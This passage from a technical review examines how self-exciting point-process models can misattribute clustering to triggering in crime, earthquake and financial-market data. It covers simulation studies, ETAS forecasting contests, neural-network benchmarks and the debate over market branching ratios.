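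Records of two kinds of event can also suggest a direction of influence that doesn't exist. In *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, Jung and Lee (2026) consider two streams of events that respond to the same hidden signal with different delays. No event triggers another, but the best linear forecast from past events has the form of a self-exciting model in which each stream also excites the other, more strongly in one direction. The imbalance grows with the strength of the signal. Jung and Lee also built a truly self-exciting process with the same average rates and the same correlations between pairs of events. Statistics on groups of three events can distinguish the two processes in simulated records, but much less reliably when the signal is weak.

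### Why the standard test passes

Filimonov and Sornette ran the usual goodness-of-fit test on their fits, and it did not reject the self-exciting model for the records made of independent events. The test is a more formal version of the rescaling that Ogata applied to earthquakes. For each event, the analyst adds up the fitted intensity from the start of the record to that moment, which gives the expected number of events by then under the model. If the model is right, the gaps between successive totals are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the gaps in a perfectly random stream. The formula U = 1 − e^(−gap) converts the gaps into numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether they are, and a Ljung–Box test checks whether successive numbers are correlated.

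All of this depends only on how high the fitted intensity was at each moment, not on what caused it. When n is close to 1 and the kernel is slow, the background contributes almost nothing, and the intensity is in effect a weighted average of the recent rate of events. On a day with 4,000 independent events, the average over the latest 200 is typically within 7% of the true rate. It lags at the start of each day but catches up after about one-twentieth of the day's events. The rescaled gaps then look almost as they should, because errors of a few per cent are hard to notice in gaps that vary at random from almost nothing to several times their mean.

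The test could not distinguish between the two models of the invented households in the previous section, even in principle, because models with the same intensity also have the same rescaled gaps.

Filimonov and Sornette also generated events with the seismologists' kernel and fitted a slightly different power-law kernel. The estimates of n were too high by about 0.2 or more whenever the true ratio exceeded 0.3, and the test usually could not reject a wrong kernel when the true ratio was below about 0.7. The Akaike information criterion, a score that weighs fit against the number of parameters, selected the right kernel in these simulations. However, the right kernel was among the candidates, and an analyst of real data cannot be sure that it is.

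### Errors in the other direction

Other errors make the estimate too low. One occurs because the record omits parents before its start and offspring after its end. How much this matters depends on the kernel. For the slow kernel that the disputed market study had reported, Filimonov and Sornette calculate that 5% of an event's direct offspring arrive more than about 490 trading days later. They also generated records with a true ratio of 0.99 and such slow kernels, then fitted an exponential kernel to half an hour at a time. The estimates were far too low.

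The edge of the map can also bias the estimate. Reinhart and Greenhouse simulated two years of crimes with a true ratio of 0.5, and their fit gave 0.34 because many offspring fell outside the map. When they counted offspring only for crimes well inside the map and not too close to the end of the period, the estimate rose to 0.47. This shrinks the sample, since crimes near the edge no longer count as parents.

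A background rate that is too flexible can also hide triggering. If it follows every rise and fall in the total rate, it leaves no clustering for the kernel to fit, and n falls towards 0. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) compares several degrees of flexibility on real trading sessions. Fits with a constant or very stiff background gave higher branching ratios than a fit that could follow changes over tens of minutes, and the paper concludes that the stiff fits overestimate the ratio. Filimonov and Sornette's simulations make that conclusion plausible. But nobody knows the true ratio in a real session, and a background that can change within half an hour will also absorb any real triggering that lasts that long. The upward and downward errors have separate sources, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

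### Risk factors on a simulated map

Reinhart and Greenhouse used simulations mainly to study what happens when a crime model omits either a risk factor or the triggering of one crime by another. They divided an artificial city into cells and gave each cell two risk factors, which set its background rate of crime. Each crime could also trigger others nearby, with a branching ratio between 0 and almost 1.

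They first ignored the triggering and ran an ordinary regression of the number of crimes in each cell on the risk factors, as many studies of crime maps do. As the branching ratio rose, the estimated effects of both factors shrank towards zero. The regression could also show an effect for a factor that had none. In one simulation, a square in the middle of the map had a higher background rate, and a ring around it had no effect of its own. Some of the crimes triggered by those in the square fell in the ring, so the regression estimated that being in the ring raised the risk. If the ring were a strip of bars around a housing estate, a city might close the bars even though they had not raised the risk.

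The opposite mistake is to overestimate triggering. Reinhart and Greenhouse fitted a self-exciting model to a hundred simulated crime records but left out one of the two risk factors. The estimated branching ratio was too high by 0.18 on average, and the estimated decay time was too long by 70%, because repeated crimes in the same places were fitted as more and longer-lasting triggering. In an ordinary linear regression, leaving out a factor does not bias the estimated effect of another factor that is unrelated to it. In the self-exciting model, the omission biased the triggering estimates even when the two factors were unrelated, and when they were correlated it also biased the estimated effect of the remaining factor.

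The rescaling test can sometimes reveal this error. In one simulated record with a missing risk factor, the model expected only 350 crimes by the time 500 had happened. The fitted model can produce a high rate only after crimes have accumulated, so it predicted too few at first and caught up later by predicting too many. A drift like this only indicates that something is wrong with the model, and the analyst still has to work out what is missing.

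Reinhart and Greenhouse then fitted their model to 2,892 real burglaries that the Pittsburgh police recorded between June 2011 and June 2012, adding information in steps. The last column of the table is 1/(1 − n), the average size of a family, including the background burglary that starts it.

| Information in the model | Branching ratio (95% interval) | Decay time | Burglaries per family |
|---|---|---|---|
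| Population density | 0.76 (0.72–0.81) | 52 days | 4.2 |
| Also residents' age, sex and race, home ownership, and whether anyone lives on the block | 0.59 (0.54–0.64) | 47 days | 2.4 |
| Also recent thefts and car thefts nearby | 0.45 (0.40–0.49) | 41 days | 1.8 |

If the branching ratio measures triggering, a patrol that stops one background burglary prevents 4.2 burglaries under the first fit and 1.8 under the third. No two of the intervals overlap, since each allows for chance but not for missing information. The intervals are also too narrow even when the model is correct. In 350 simulations where the fitted model was the true one, 95% intervals of this type contained the true branching ratio only 63% of the time. The Pittsburgh fits still showed the drift that a missing risk factor produces, and Reinhart and Greenhouse think the estimates of triggering may still be too high.

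The problem also occurs outside crime research. In the simulations in *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures*, a model that ignored differences between patients underestimated the background rate of seizures and overestimated how much one seizure excites others. Such errors affect how large a cluster doctors expect after a first seizure. The study's own model, which accounts for those differences, estimates an average of 2.2 seizures per cluster.

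### Choosing between simulated towns

Criminologists have also used simulations to argue the opposite, that burglary does trigger burglary. In *Repeat burglary victimisation* (2008), Johnson simulated burglaries at the 590,856 residential addresses of Merseyside, the English county around Liverpool, and compared them with the 50,691 that the police had recorded there over four years. Some versions of the simulation followed the flag theory, and others included a boost.

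Johnson scored each version by adding up the squared differences between the simulated and recorded values, so a lower score means a better match. The flag versions scored between 54,549 and 192,702, and the boost versions between 6,725 and 29,223. Adding more differences between homes did not bring the flag versions close to the boost versions. A flag version in which every home ran the same risk scored 75,337, and versions that also took account of security features or types of housing scored worse. Differences in risk could produce realistic-looking concentrations of burglary on the map but could not reproduce the timing of repeat burglaries.

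If a home's risk is constant and it has exactly two burglaries in four years, the chance that they fall within a month of each other is only about 4%, however high the risk is. Making some homes riskier produces more repeats, but it does not make them follow one another more quickly. A small boost in risk after each burglary may be enough to correct the timing, though. In Johnson's initial setting, cutting every home's risk by 2.6% was enough to keep the boost from raising the number of burglaries above the recorded total.

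Short, D'Orsogna and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Modeling Repeat and Near-Repeat Burglary Effects*, reached a similar result with burglaries in Long Beach, California. They derived how long the gaps between repeat burglaries would be if fixed differences in risk were the only cause, and the real gaps did not match. The real gaps did fit a model in which each burglary changes the likelihood of the next, as well as simulations that used the model's fitted values.

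Both studies are good evidence against fixed differences as the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence for a boost, because such comparisons can only rank the models researchers thought to include. The rejected flag theory assumes that a home's risk stays the same for years, but a risk that rises and falls within weeks, as in the invented box with the crew, can also produce quick repeats. Establishing a boost by elimination would require ruling out every process of this sort. Still, fixed differences were the rival explanation that criminologists actually held, and after these two studies it is hard to defend them as the only cause of repeat burglary.

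## Earthquake physics and forecasting contests

The burglary simulations supported the boost explanation by ruling out one rival. Seismologists have another kind of evidence for triggering, because they can calculate how an earthquake affects the surrounding rock without using data on later earthquakes.

### Evidence that does not come from the fit

When part of a fault slips, stress falls on the part that moved and rises elsewhere, for example just beyond its ends. Seismologists estimate the slip from seismograms and from measured movements of the ground. They then calculate the change in Coulomb stress on nearby faults:

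ΔC = Δτ + f Δσ

Here Δτ is the change in the stress that pushes the two sides of a fault past each other, Δσ is the change in the stress that pulls them apart, and f is a friction coefficient. A positive ΔC brings a fault closer to slipping. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) reviews the evidence that aftershocks concentrate on the ruptured fault and in areas where ΔC is positive. A hidden shared cause, like the burglary crew in the box's invented example, would have to raise the risk in just those areas at just that time.

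The match is far from perfect. In *Static Coulomb stress-based Southern California earthquake forecasts*, Strader and Jackson (2015) found that Southern California earthquakes tend to start where the stress has risen or fallen by more than 0.5 megapascals. Fewer than expected started in areas where older earthquakes had raised the stress.

Stress changes may also explain the Omori law. In 1994 James Dieterich used laboratory experiments on rock to model how a population of faults responds to a sudden rise in stress. In his model, the earthquake rate jumps and then falls roughly as 1/t, much as the rate of aftershocks does. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) treats ETAS as a summary of many such interactions. A full calculation is impractical because each aftershock changes the stress again and many faults are invisible.

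Passing seismic waves provide a third line of evidence. They shake a fault only briefly, yet they set off aftershocks even in stress shadows, the areas where the rupture lowered the Coulomb stress. The waves' arrival time can be calculated from physics without using the earthquake record, so a jump in small earthquakes at that moment is difficult to attribute to anything else. Burglary has no equivalent of any of these three lines of evidence.

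### The ETAS kernel, part by part

The modern kernel depends on the time t since the earlier earthquake, the distance r from it and its magnitude m. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, use this version:

g(t, r, m) = k e^(a(m − M_c)) × e^(−t/τ) / (t + c)^(1+ω) × 1 / (r² + d e^(γ(m − M_c)))^(1+ρ)

M_c is the completeness magnitude, above which instruments detect nearly every earthquake. The other letters, except t, r and m, are constants that researchers estimate from the earthquake record, along with the background rate μ.

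| Part | Effect | Physical reading |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Constant background rate | Slow movement of the plates |
| k e^(a(m − M_c)) | Larger earthquakes trigger more | Larger ruptures load more faults |
| 1/(t + c)^(1+ω) | Omori decay | Agrees with laboratory friction |
| c | Short delay before the decay sets in | Doubtful, since records miss many early aftershocks |
| e^(−t/τ) | Ends the sequence eventually | Mostly a mathematical need |
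| d e^(γ(m − M_c)) | Larger earthquakes reach further | Larger ruptures are longer |
| r | Same effect in every direction | None, since real aftershocks follow faults |

Zhu lists fitted values of c and ω for two neighbouring regions of California. Around the Salton Sea, c is about two minutes and ω is 0.035, so the rate of direct aftershocks ten days after an earthquake is about a tenth of the rate one day after it. Around the San Jacinto fault, c is under four seconds and ω is negative, so without the cut-off e^(−t/τ) the model would give each earthquake infinitely many aftershocks. Such large differences between nearby regions suggest that these constants are not simple properties of the rock.

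### Where ETAS is wrong

Seismologists commonly accept that ETAS is misspecified, meaning that the true process does not have the model's form, and Stockman and colleagues list several reasons. An ETAS kernel can only add to the earthquake rate, so the model cannot represent an earthquake that makes others less likely by relieving stress. Activity before some large earthquakes also departs from the model's assumptions.

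The standard ETAS model most clearly gets the mechanism wrong in swarms, which are bursts of earthquakes without a dominant first one. According to Zhu, their common causes are fluid moving through the rock and faults creeping without shaking. Pumping fluid into a well can also cause them. The earthquakes move through the rock with the fluid or creep, much as burglaries move with the crew committing them. The standard model has no term for these causes, so it can explain the burst only as earthquakes triggering one another. Seismologists have built versions with changing parameters for swarms.

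The model also spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions. After the magnitude 7.5 Noto earthquake in Japan in January 2024, aftershocks extended about 150 kilometres along a line from north-east to south-west. The US Geological Survey's operational model, a simpler relative of ETAS, forecast them across a broad circular area. ETAS has the same weakness in the first hours, but its later forecasts follow the fault better because each recorded aftershock becomes a new centre from which the model spreads further aftershocks.

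The last problem is that no catalogue, as seismologists call their record of events, includes every earthquake. In Zhu's Salton Sea fit, an extra unit of magnitude multiplies the number of direct aftershocks by about 2.4, but earthquakes one unit smaller are almost six times as common. As a group, the smaller earthquakes therefore trigger more than twice as many aftershocks as the larger ones. If this pattern continues below the smallest recorded magnitude, undetected earthquakes do much of the triggering.

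Didier Sornette and Maximilian Werner showed in 2005 that such undetected earthquakes bias estimates of both the clustering and the background. Burglaries just outside the edge of the map have a similar effect, but the undetected parent earthquakes are everywhere, and the model may also assign their offspring to some other earthquake.

Earthquake catalogues are least complete just after a large earthquake, when its waves and those of the larger aftershocks hide the smaller aftershocks. Stockman and colleagues calculate the smallest detectable magnitude as M/2 − 0.25 − log₁₀(t), where M is the main earthquake's magnitude and t is the number of days since it struck. For a magnitude 7 earthquake, this gives about 4.6 after one hour and 3.25 after one day.

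Missing aftershocks can hide the Omori law. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the earthquake rate fell after four major episodes in central Italy in 2016 and 2017. For earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, the rate fell as 1/t^0.72 to 1/t^1.08. When they counted every recorded earthquake, the rate hardly fell at all, which they attribute partly to changes in how many small earthquakes the catalogue included.

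### How forecasters compete

The usual score is the log-likelihood, which sums the logarithm of the model's intensity at the time and place of each earthquake, then subtracts the total number of earthquakes the model expected. To score well, a model must give high intensity where earthquakes occur without giving it everywhere.

Suppose a region has 12 earthquakes in a year, all in the same month. One forecast is for one earthquake a month all year. Another is for nine in the active month and three over the rest of the year, so both total 12. During the active month, the second forecast's rate is nine times the first's, so its score is higher by log 9, or about 2.2, per earthquake. This difference is called the information gain per event.

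The score, like the rescaling test, depends only on the intensity, so the two models of the invented households would tie in any such contest, however long it ran.

A second method compares real earthquakes with simulated catalogues. At the start of each day, the model generates thousands of possible versions of the next 24 hours. If the real number of earthquakes falls in the most extreme 5% of simulated numbers, the model fails the number test for that day. A correct model should pass on about 95% of days. Similar tests cover locations and magnitudes. Older tests assumed that the number of earthquakes in a forecast follows a Poisson distribution, which is wrong for clustered events. William Savran used tests without that assumption to evaluate how well a version of ETAS that includes known faults forecast the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California.

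The strictest contests are prospective, meaning that forecasters fix their models before the earthquakes happen. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs such tests at centres that automatically run researchers' submitted models for years. *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP)*, a page by SCEC, the Californian earthquake centre that hosts one of the sites, lists centres in California, New Zealand, Japan, China and Europe, with 442 models under evaluation.

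Testing models on new earthquakes matters because a researcher who already knows the outcome can tune a model to it, even unintentionally. In retrospective tests in California, several hybrid models, which combine different kinds of information, had beaten a simple map of smoothed past earthquakes. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasts* reports that none of them forecast later earthquakes significantly better than the map did.

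The largest test of next-day forecasts ran in California from August 2007 to August 2018 and covered 27 models and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. According to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. Models most often failed on the number, which is the quantity that triggering affects most directly. Newer models did better, as did those calibrated on smaller earthquakes, but Bayona, Serafini and colleagues show in the study's supplementary material that the gains from using smaller earthquakes were not statistically significant. Their comparison of models for magnitude 4.95 and above rests on only 13 earthquakes.

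ETAS wins these contests mainly after large earthquakes. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) compares an ETAS model day by day with a forecast that never changes. ETAS did much better after every earthquake above magnitude 6 but worse when an earthquake struck on a quiet day. The unchanging forecast averages aftershocks into its rate, so on quiet days that rate is higher than the ETAS background rate.

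That leaves the large earthquakes that arrive without a foreshock. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, find it extremely impressive that ETAS still fits well in prospective tests. But they judge most versions to be scarcely better than a constant rate at forecasting the very largest earthquakes. Most versions draw each magnitude at random, regardless of earlier earthquakes. The log-likelihood also weights forecasts of magnitude 3 and magnitude 7 earthquakes equally. They suggest treating ETAS as a null model that better models should have to beat, and point out that Ogata used it in much this way in 1988.

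### Stress-based rivals

According to Zhu, physics-based forecasts seldom outperform ETAS, though models that calculate stress changes ought to do so if contests rewarded the right mechanism. These Coulomb rate-and-state models forecast the rate of earthquakes by combining the change in Coulomb stress with Dieterich's friction law. *Question-driven ensembles of flexible ETAS models* (2022) summarizes two studies that compared them with ETAS, on the 2016 earthquakes in central Italy and on the Ridgecrest earthquakes. In both, the stress-based forecasts improved as the models became more complex, and the most complex one did about as well as ETAS.

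One reason is that they need a map of how the fault slipped. Several maps usually fit the same measurements, and the map may be poor in the first days, when aftershocks are most frequent. ETAS needs only the catalogue, and the aftershocks in it show where stress probably rose.

Another reason is that a calculation based only on the main earthquake leaves out most of the triggering. An earthquake triggers on average n aftershocks directly and n/(1 − n) in total, so indirect aftershocks make up a share n of the total. If n is 0.8, four out of five aftershocks are triggered by other aftershocks. *Importance of direct and indirect triggered seismicity* derives this result and casts doubt on the relevance of stress forecasts that ignore the aftershocks' own stress changes. More complex models can include those changes, which may explain part of the improvement in Italy and at Ridgecrest.

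The stress-based models include more of the accepted cause, but their inputs are harder to measure. Their results are therefore weak evidence against stress triggering. The success of ETAS is likewise weak evidence for the details of its kernel.

### Neural networks enter the contest

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues published the first widely noticed use of deep learning on aftershocks. They trained a neural network to forecast aftershock locations from the stress change around a rupture, and it beat the classical Coulomb criterion. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its accuracy with a two-parameter model. The Coulomb criterion was a weak baseline, and the network's success did not show that the task needed deep learning.

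Machine-learning researchers then built neural point processes, which replace the fixed kernel with a network that learns how past events change the intensity. Many tested them on a set of Japanese earthquakes that Ricky Chen and colleagues had prepared in 2021. Stockman and colleagues found serious faults in the 2021 work. Chen and colleagues had left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. They had also assigned months alternately to training and testing, so a network could learn from the aftermath of earthquakes it later had to forecast. They had compared their networks, which forecast both times and locations, with a self-exciting model that forecast only times.

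Stockman and colleagues restored the missing period, put the test years after the training years and reran three of the networks to measure the effect of these flaws. The table gives each network's information gain over a constant rate.

| Network | Original data | Corrected data | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSTPP | 12.16 | 2.76 | 77% |
| DeepSTPP | 11.77 | 2.95 | 75% |
| NSTPP | 11.26 | 1.99 | 82% |

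The correction dealt with both the mixed months and the missing earthquake, so the figures do not show the separate effect of each.

The replacement benchmark, EarthquakeNPP, uses catalogues covering parts of California between 1971 and 2021, with minimum magnitudes from 0.6 to 3.0, and the test period always comes last. The benchmark compares ETAS with five neural models, all with previously reported good results on earthquakes.

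None of the five beat ETAS overall. Three give an intensity or a probability that can be scored by log-likelihood. They came close to ETAS on the timing of earthquakes and were sometimes slightly better, but ETAS did better on location for every catalogue. The other two, SMASH and DSTPP, can only generate events, so Stockman and colleagues simulated each day 10,000 times with each of them and with ETAS. The table shows the percentage of days on which each model passed the number test and the location test.

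| Catalogue | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All California | 95.8 / 92.0 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.7 / 88.6 |
| Southern California | 92.6 / 88.3 | 69.6 / 51.1 | 27.4 / 6.1 |
| San Jacinto fault (QTM) | 95.4 / 91.7 | 81.7 / 55.6 | 85.7 / 85.7 |
| Salton Sea (QTM) | 93.6 / 90.9 | 75.8 / 53.6 | 87.7 / 88.8 |
| San Jacinto fault (White) | 88.3 / 86.6 | 69.3 / 84.5 | 0.5 / 30.9 |

ETAS had an advantage because it used the magnitudes of past earthquakes and the neural models did not. Two of the networks also used only the latest 20 events. The busiest test day in the statewide catalogue had 1,241 earthquakes, so 20 events covered about 23 minutes on average, and the main earthquake would soon have dropped out of the input. The networks fell furthest behind ETAS after large earthquakes. They did better in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background, and one of them beat ETAS on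 timing during a swarm near the Salton Sea in 2017. The ETAS mechanism is least convincing in quiet periods and swarms.

Stockman and colleagues also ran the contest on a catalogue they had simulated from ETAS, for which ETAS was exactly right. The networks did much as they had on real earthquakes, coming close to ETAS on timing but failing on locations. So ETAS's win on the real catalogues is little evidence that its account of earthquakes is true, because it would probably have beaten these five networks either way.

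Other networks have done better on timing alone. In 2023, studies by Kelian Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues and by Stockman and colleagues reported moderate gains over a version of ETAS without locations. In 2026, Xiong and colleagues fed a neural network both the recent earthquakes and the output of a fitted ETAS model. This hybrid had the best average timing score on all five catalogues they took from EarthquakeNPP. It used small earthquakes that their ETAS comparison left out, because ETAS gives unreliable results when a catalogue is incomplete. In the Italian sequences it scored better than ETAS on 55% to 58% of earthquakes, so its advantage was broad but modest.

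Zhu's QuakeGen is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and it produces maps of expected earthquakes from maps of recent ones. It beat ETAS on daily forecasts for two Californian regions, but the comparison favoured QuakeGen because Zhu's daily ETAS forecast counted only aftershocks of earthquakes that had already happened when the forecast began. New earthquakes during the forecast period trigger others, and *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations* (2019) argues that forecasts have to include them. As expected from this omission, the ETAS forecasts typically reached 80% of the observed number of earthquakes over one day and only 63% over a week. In a separate test on eight earthquake sequences, Zhu simulated ETAS with all generations included, and the two models did about equally well.

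In ETAS, earthquakes trigger one another. QuakeGen only learns a relation between past and future maps, with no parents, offspring or kernel. A tie between such different models cannot show whether earthquakes trigger one another. Seismologists believe they do because of the evidence from stress calculations, friction experiments and passing seismic waves.

A network can also inherit a mechanism from its training data. *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that was trained only on a 1,000-year catalogue simulated with ETAS. In the simulation, the earthquake rate rises only after an earthquake, so the months before new activity contain no sign of it. The network therefore gives no warning before a new burst of earthquakes off Japan. If real earthquakes sometimes give warning signs,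 the network could not have learned them.

A model that forecasts earthquakes well can still mislead people about what to do. During a swarm near the Salton Sea in September 2016, the daily ETAS forecasts rose and fell with the activity, because yesterday's earthquakes are a good guide to today's, whatever is causing them. If a similar swarm occurred next to a well where a company was pumping fluid underground, ETAS might also forecast the next day's earthquakes well. But it attributes them to earlier earthquakes, so it would give the same forecast whether or not the company stopped pumping.

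## The dispute over how far markets drive themselves

Seismologists can calculate the stress that one earthquake puts on another fault, but nobody can make a similar calculation for the effect of one price change on another. To find out what sets off a burst of trading, economists rely mostly on the trading record, and since 2012 they have argued about what a branching ratio fitted to that record means.

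According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices move only when new information arrives. The investor George Soros held instead that traders largely react to one another, which he called reflexivity. If price changes follow a self-exciting model with a steady background, and that background consists of news, then n is the share of price changes that earlier price changes caused, and its fitted value would measure how far a market drives itself.

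### Two estimates from the same market

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, made this claim for the E-mini S&P 500 future. Their data covered January 1998 to August 2010 and included about 24 million changes in the midpoint price. They fitted the model, with an exponential kernel, to 10, 20 or 30 minutes at a time to keep the background rate roughly constant. The average n was about 0.3 until 2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They interpreted this to mean that news caused about 70% of price changes in 1998 and less than 30% since 2007. They linked the change to automated trading, which grew rapidly over the same years.

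They reported that only 0.12% of the ten-minute windows failed the goodness-of-fit test. But their timestamps were rounded to the second, so they placed the events at random within each second 50 times and counted a window as a failure only if it failed all 50 times. More than half of the one-hour windows failed. They also scattered each day's price changes at random over the day, and the estimates of n fell well below those from the real data. This confirms that the price changes cluster, but it isn't evidence for triggering in particular, because scattering removes clustering of any origin.

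They also compared two days in 2010 with similar falls in price. On 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, n stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the "flash crash", it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95, having left its normal range about fifteen minutes earlier. One would expect this difference if news caused the April fall and traders' reactions to one another caused the May one. The comparison is suggestive, but they picked the two days after the fact.

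Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the same future from 1998 to 2011 and got a different answer. They used two months of data at a time and a kernel that decays slowly, as a power law, and n stayed around 1 throughout. They concluded that the market had always driven itself almost entirely and that only the speed had changed. The shortest delay between a price change and the changes it triggered had shrunk exponentially, roughly in step with the increase in computer speed.

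Their kernel explains how the same market could give both results. It falls roughly as 1/t^1.15, so the share of direct offspring that arrive within a time T is about 1 − (τ/T)^0.15, where τ is the shortest delay. Within half an hour, 67% arrive if τ is one second and 84% if it is a hundredth of a second. Fitting half an hour of data at a time would therefore give a rising n as τ shrank, even if the total were always 1. Hardiman and colleagues simulated records with n = 1 and shrinking delays, applied the 2012 method to them and got a rising curve much like the published one.

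Hardiman and colleagues also had a mathematical argument for n = 1. In real markets, busy periods follow busy periods over weeks, so the ratio of the variance of event counts to their mean keeps growing as the counting windows get longer. With a constant background rate, only n = 1 allows that. But at n = 1 the average rate stays finite only if the background rate is zero, meaning no news at all. They accepted this as a limiting case, in which self-generated events overwhelm those due to news. They conceded that there was still no detailed mechanism to explain why markets should sit exactly at the critical value.

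The derivation is correct, but it assumes a constant background. If news or the public's interest in trading rises and falls in long waves, activity will have a long memory whatever n is.

Filimonov and Sornette centred their reply on this and on the simulations in which independent events at the real market's daily rates gave an n near 1. They also objected to how Hardiman and colleagues searched for the best fit. For March and April 2001, the likelihood has one peak at n = 1.11 and a much higher one at n = 0.08, and the published estimates lay close to the wrong peak. When Filimonov and Sornette searched more thoroughly, the two-month estimates were low until 2002, then rose, and from 2006 fluctuated between about 0.8 and 1.1. This objection therefore removes much of the support for n near 1 in the early years but little in the later ones, for which Filimonov and Sornette have to rely on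 the shifts in activity.

### The interest-rate cut of 18 September 2007

Hardiman and colleagues had allowed for one regular change in background activity, the daily pattern in which trading is heavy in the morning, light at lunch and heavy again before the close. The standard correction averages the activity at each time of day over many days and gives less weight to events at the usually busy times. The model then counts any departure from the average day as self-excitation.

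On 18 September 2007 the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75%, but the market had expected 5%. At about two in the afternoon, trading in the futures contract jumped, and the price jumped almost immediately after. Filimonov and Sornette chose this day because the cause of the jumps is beyond doubt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6,000 price changes occur in the five minutes after the announcement, and 300 occur in the same five minutes on each of the other 39 days in the record. The average is about 440. The corrected background can therefore account for at most about 440 of the 6,000, so the model has to attribute more than 90% of the burst to earlier price changes. The correction also creates a false lull on each of the other afternoons, because their 300 price changes are about a third below the average.

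The burst would not have occurred without the Federal Reserve's surprise, but everyone who had read the announcement would still have traded if one early price change had been prevented. Some traders were probably reacting to price changes rather than the announcement, but the record does not show which ones. The true self-generated share of the burst is somewhere between zero and the model's 90%.

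For their own estimates, Filimonov and Sornette left out all days with scheduled economic announcements. That avoids the error but also removes many of the days when news matters most, so their result describes the market on quieter days.

### Letting the background move

In *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, Takahiro Omi, Yoshito Hirata and Kazuyuki Aihara instead kept such days and let the background rate vary to fit them. They used 122 sessions of a future on the Nikkei, the Japanese share index, from the first half of 2016, averaging about 2,100 price moves each. The table gives n for four kinds of background and includes two individual sessions. On 1 February prices were almost flat. On 28 April the Bank of Japan disappointed investors by leaving its policy unchanged, and prices fell sharply.

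| How the background may vary within a session | Average n | 1 February | 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.81 | – | – |
| In straight lines, with bends about every two hours | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| In straight lines, with bends about every 30 minutes | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Smoothly, and faster when there are more events | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

On the quiet day, a background rate that could bend every half hour was enough. On the day of the announcement, that model gave almost twice the n of the most flexible fit, in which the background jumped at the announcement, decayed, and rose again about half an hour later. The most flexible fit also had the best score and was the only one to pass the goodness-of-fit test across all sessions. Omi and colleagues concluded that 41% of the price moves were self-generated. That may be too low, because such a flexible background also absorbs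 moves that earlier moves triggered after a long delay.

Mehdi Lallouache and Damien Challet tested how long a period such a model can cover and still pass strict tests. They used currency markets, which trade around the clock and so have no long overnight gaps. Kernels made of two or three exponentials passed for an hour or a full day, but no kernel they tried passed for longer periods. Their n was about 0.8, which is high but below the critical value. The failures over longer periods count against the two-month fits, although Hardiman and colleagues fairly pointed out that with hundreds of thousands of events, a test will reject a kernel for a tiny error. The rescaled gaps in their fits differed from the expected distribution by at most 1.1 percentage points in 1998 and 3.1 in 2009.

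In 2019 Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose how flexible the background should be, and on that basis strongly rejected the hypothesis that the markets they studied were critical. The BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily than the Akaike criterion (AIC) does. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, shows how much can depend on that choice. Lee fitted the price changes of Intel shares in May 2017 six times, changing only how often the background could take a new level. Four of the fits are below.

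| New background level every | n | Price changes directly triggered within 1 second | Within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| 30 minutes | 0.44 | 0.103 | 0.21 |
| 110 minutes | 0.59 | 0.103 | 0.22 |
| Day | 0.74 | 0.103 | 0.23 |

Lee repeated the comparison for eight stocks in two different months, with settings of 30 minutes, an hour and a day. The 30-minute setting scored best on AIC in all 16 cases and gave ratios of 0.33 to 0.70. The one-day setting scored best on BIC in 14 cases and gave ratios of 0.64 to 0.88. All of these ratios were below 1, but using BIC instead of AIC, both respectable scores, could raise Intel's from 0.44 to 0.74.

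Lee concludes that the total branching ratio cannot settle whether markets are near the critical value. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) gives the theoretical reason: in a finite record, slow triggering and a changing background can explain the same data. Lee recommends instead reporting the triggering within one second and within ten seconds, which hardly depends on the background. Lee's fits also restart each day, so they can't test the part of Hardiman and colleagues' kernel that extends from one day to the next.

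### Estimates from 2026

High ratios keep appearing in new markets. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) reports 0.75 for Bitcoin and concludes that about 75% of price changes are determined within the market. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds 0.80 in data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, with a kernel that fades in about 167 millionths of a second. At that speed, either computers are reacting or the exchange's own machinery is spacing the messages. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds electricity trading close to critical in both calm and stressed periods, with a difference of only 0.0025 between them.

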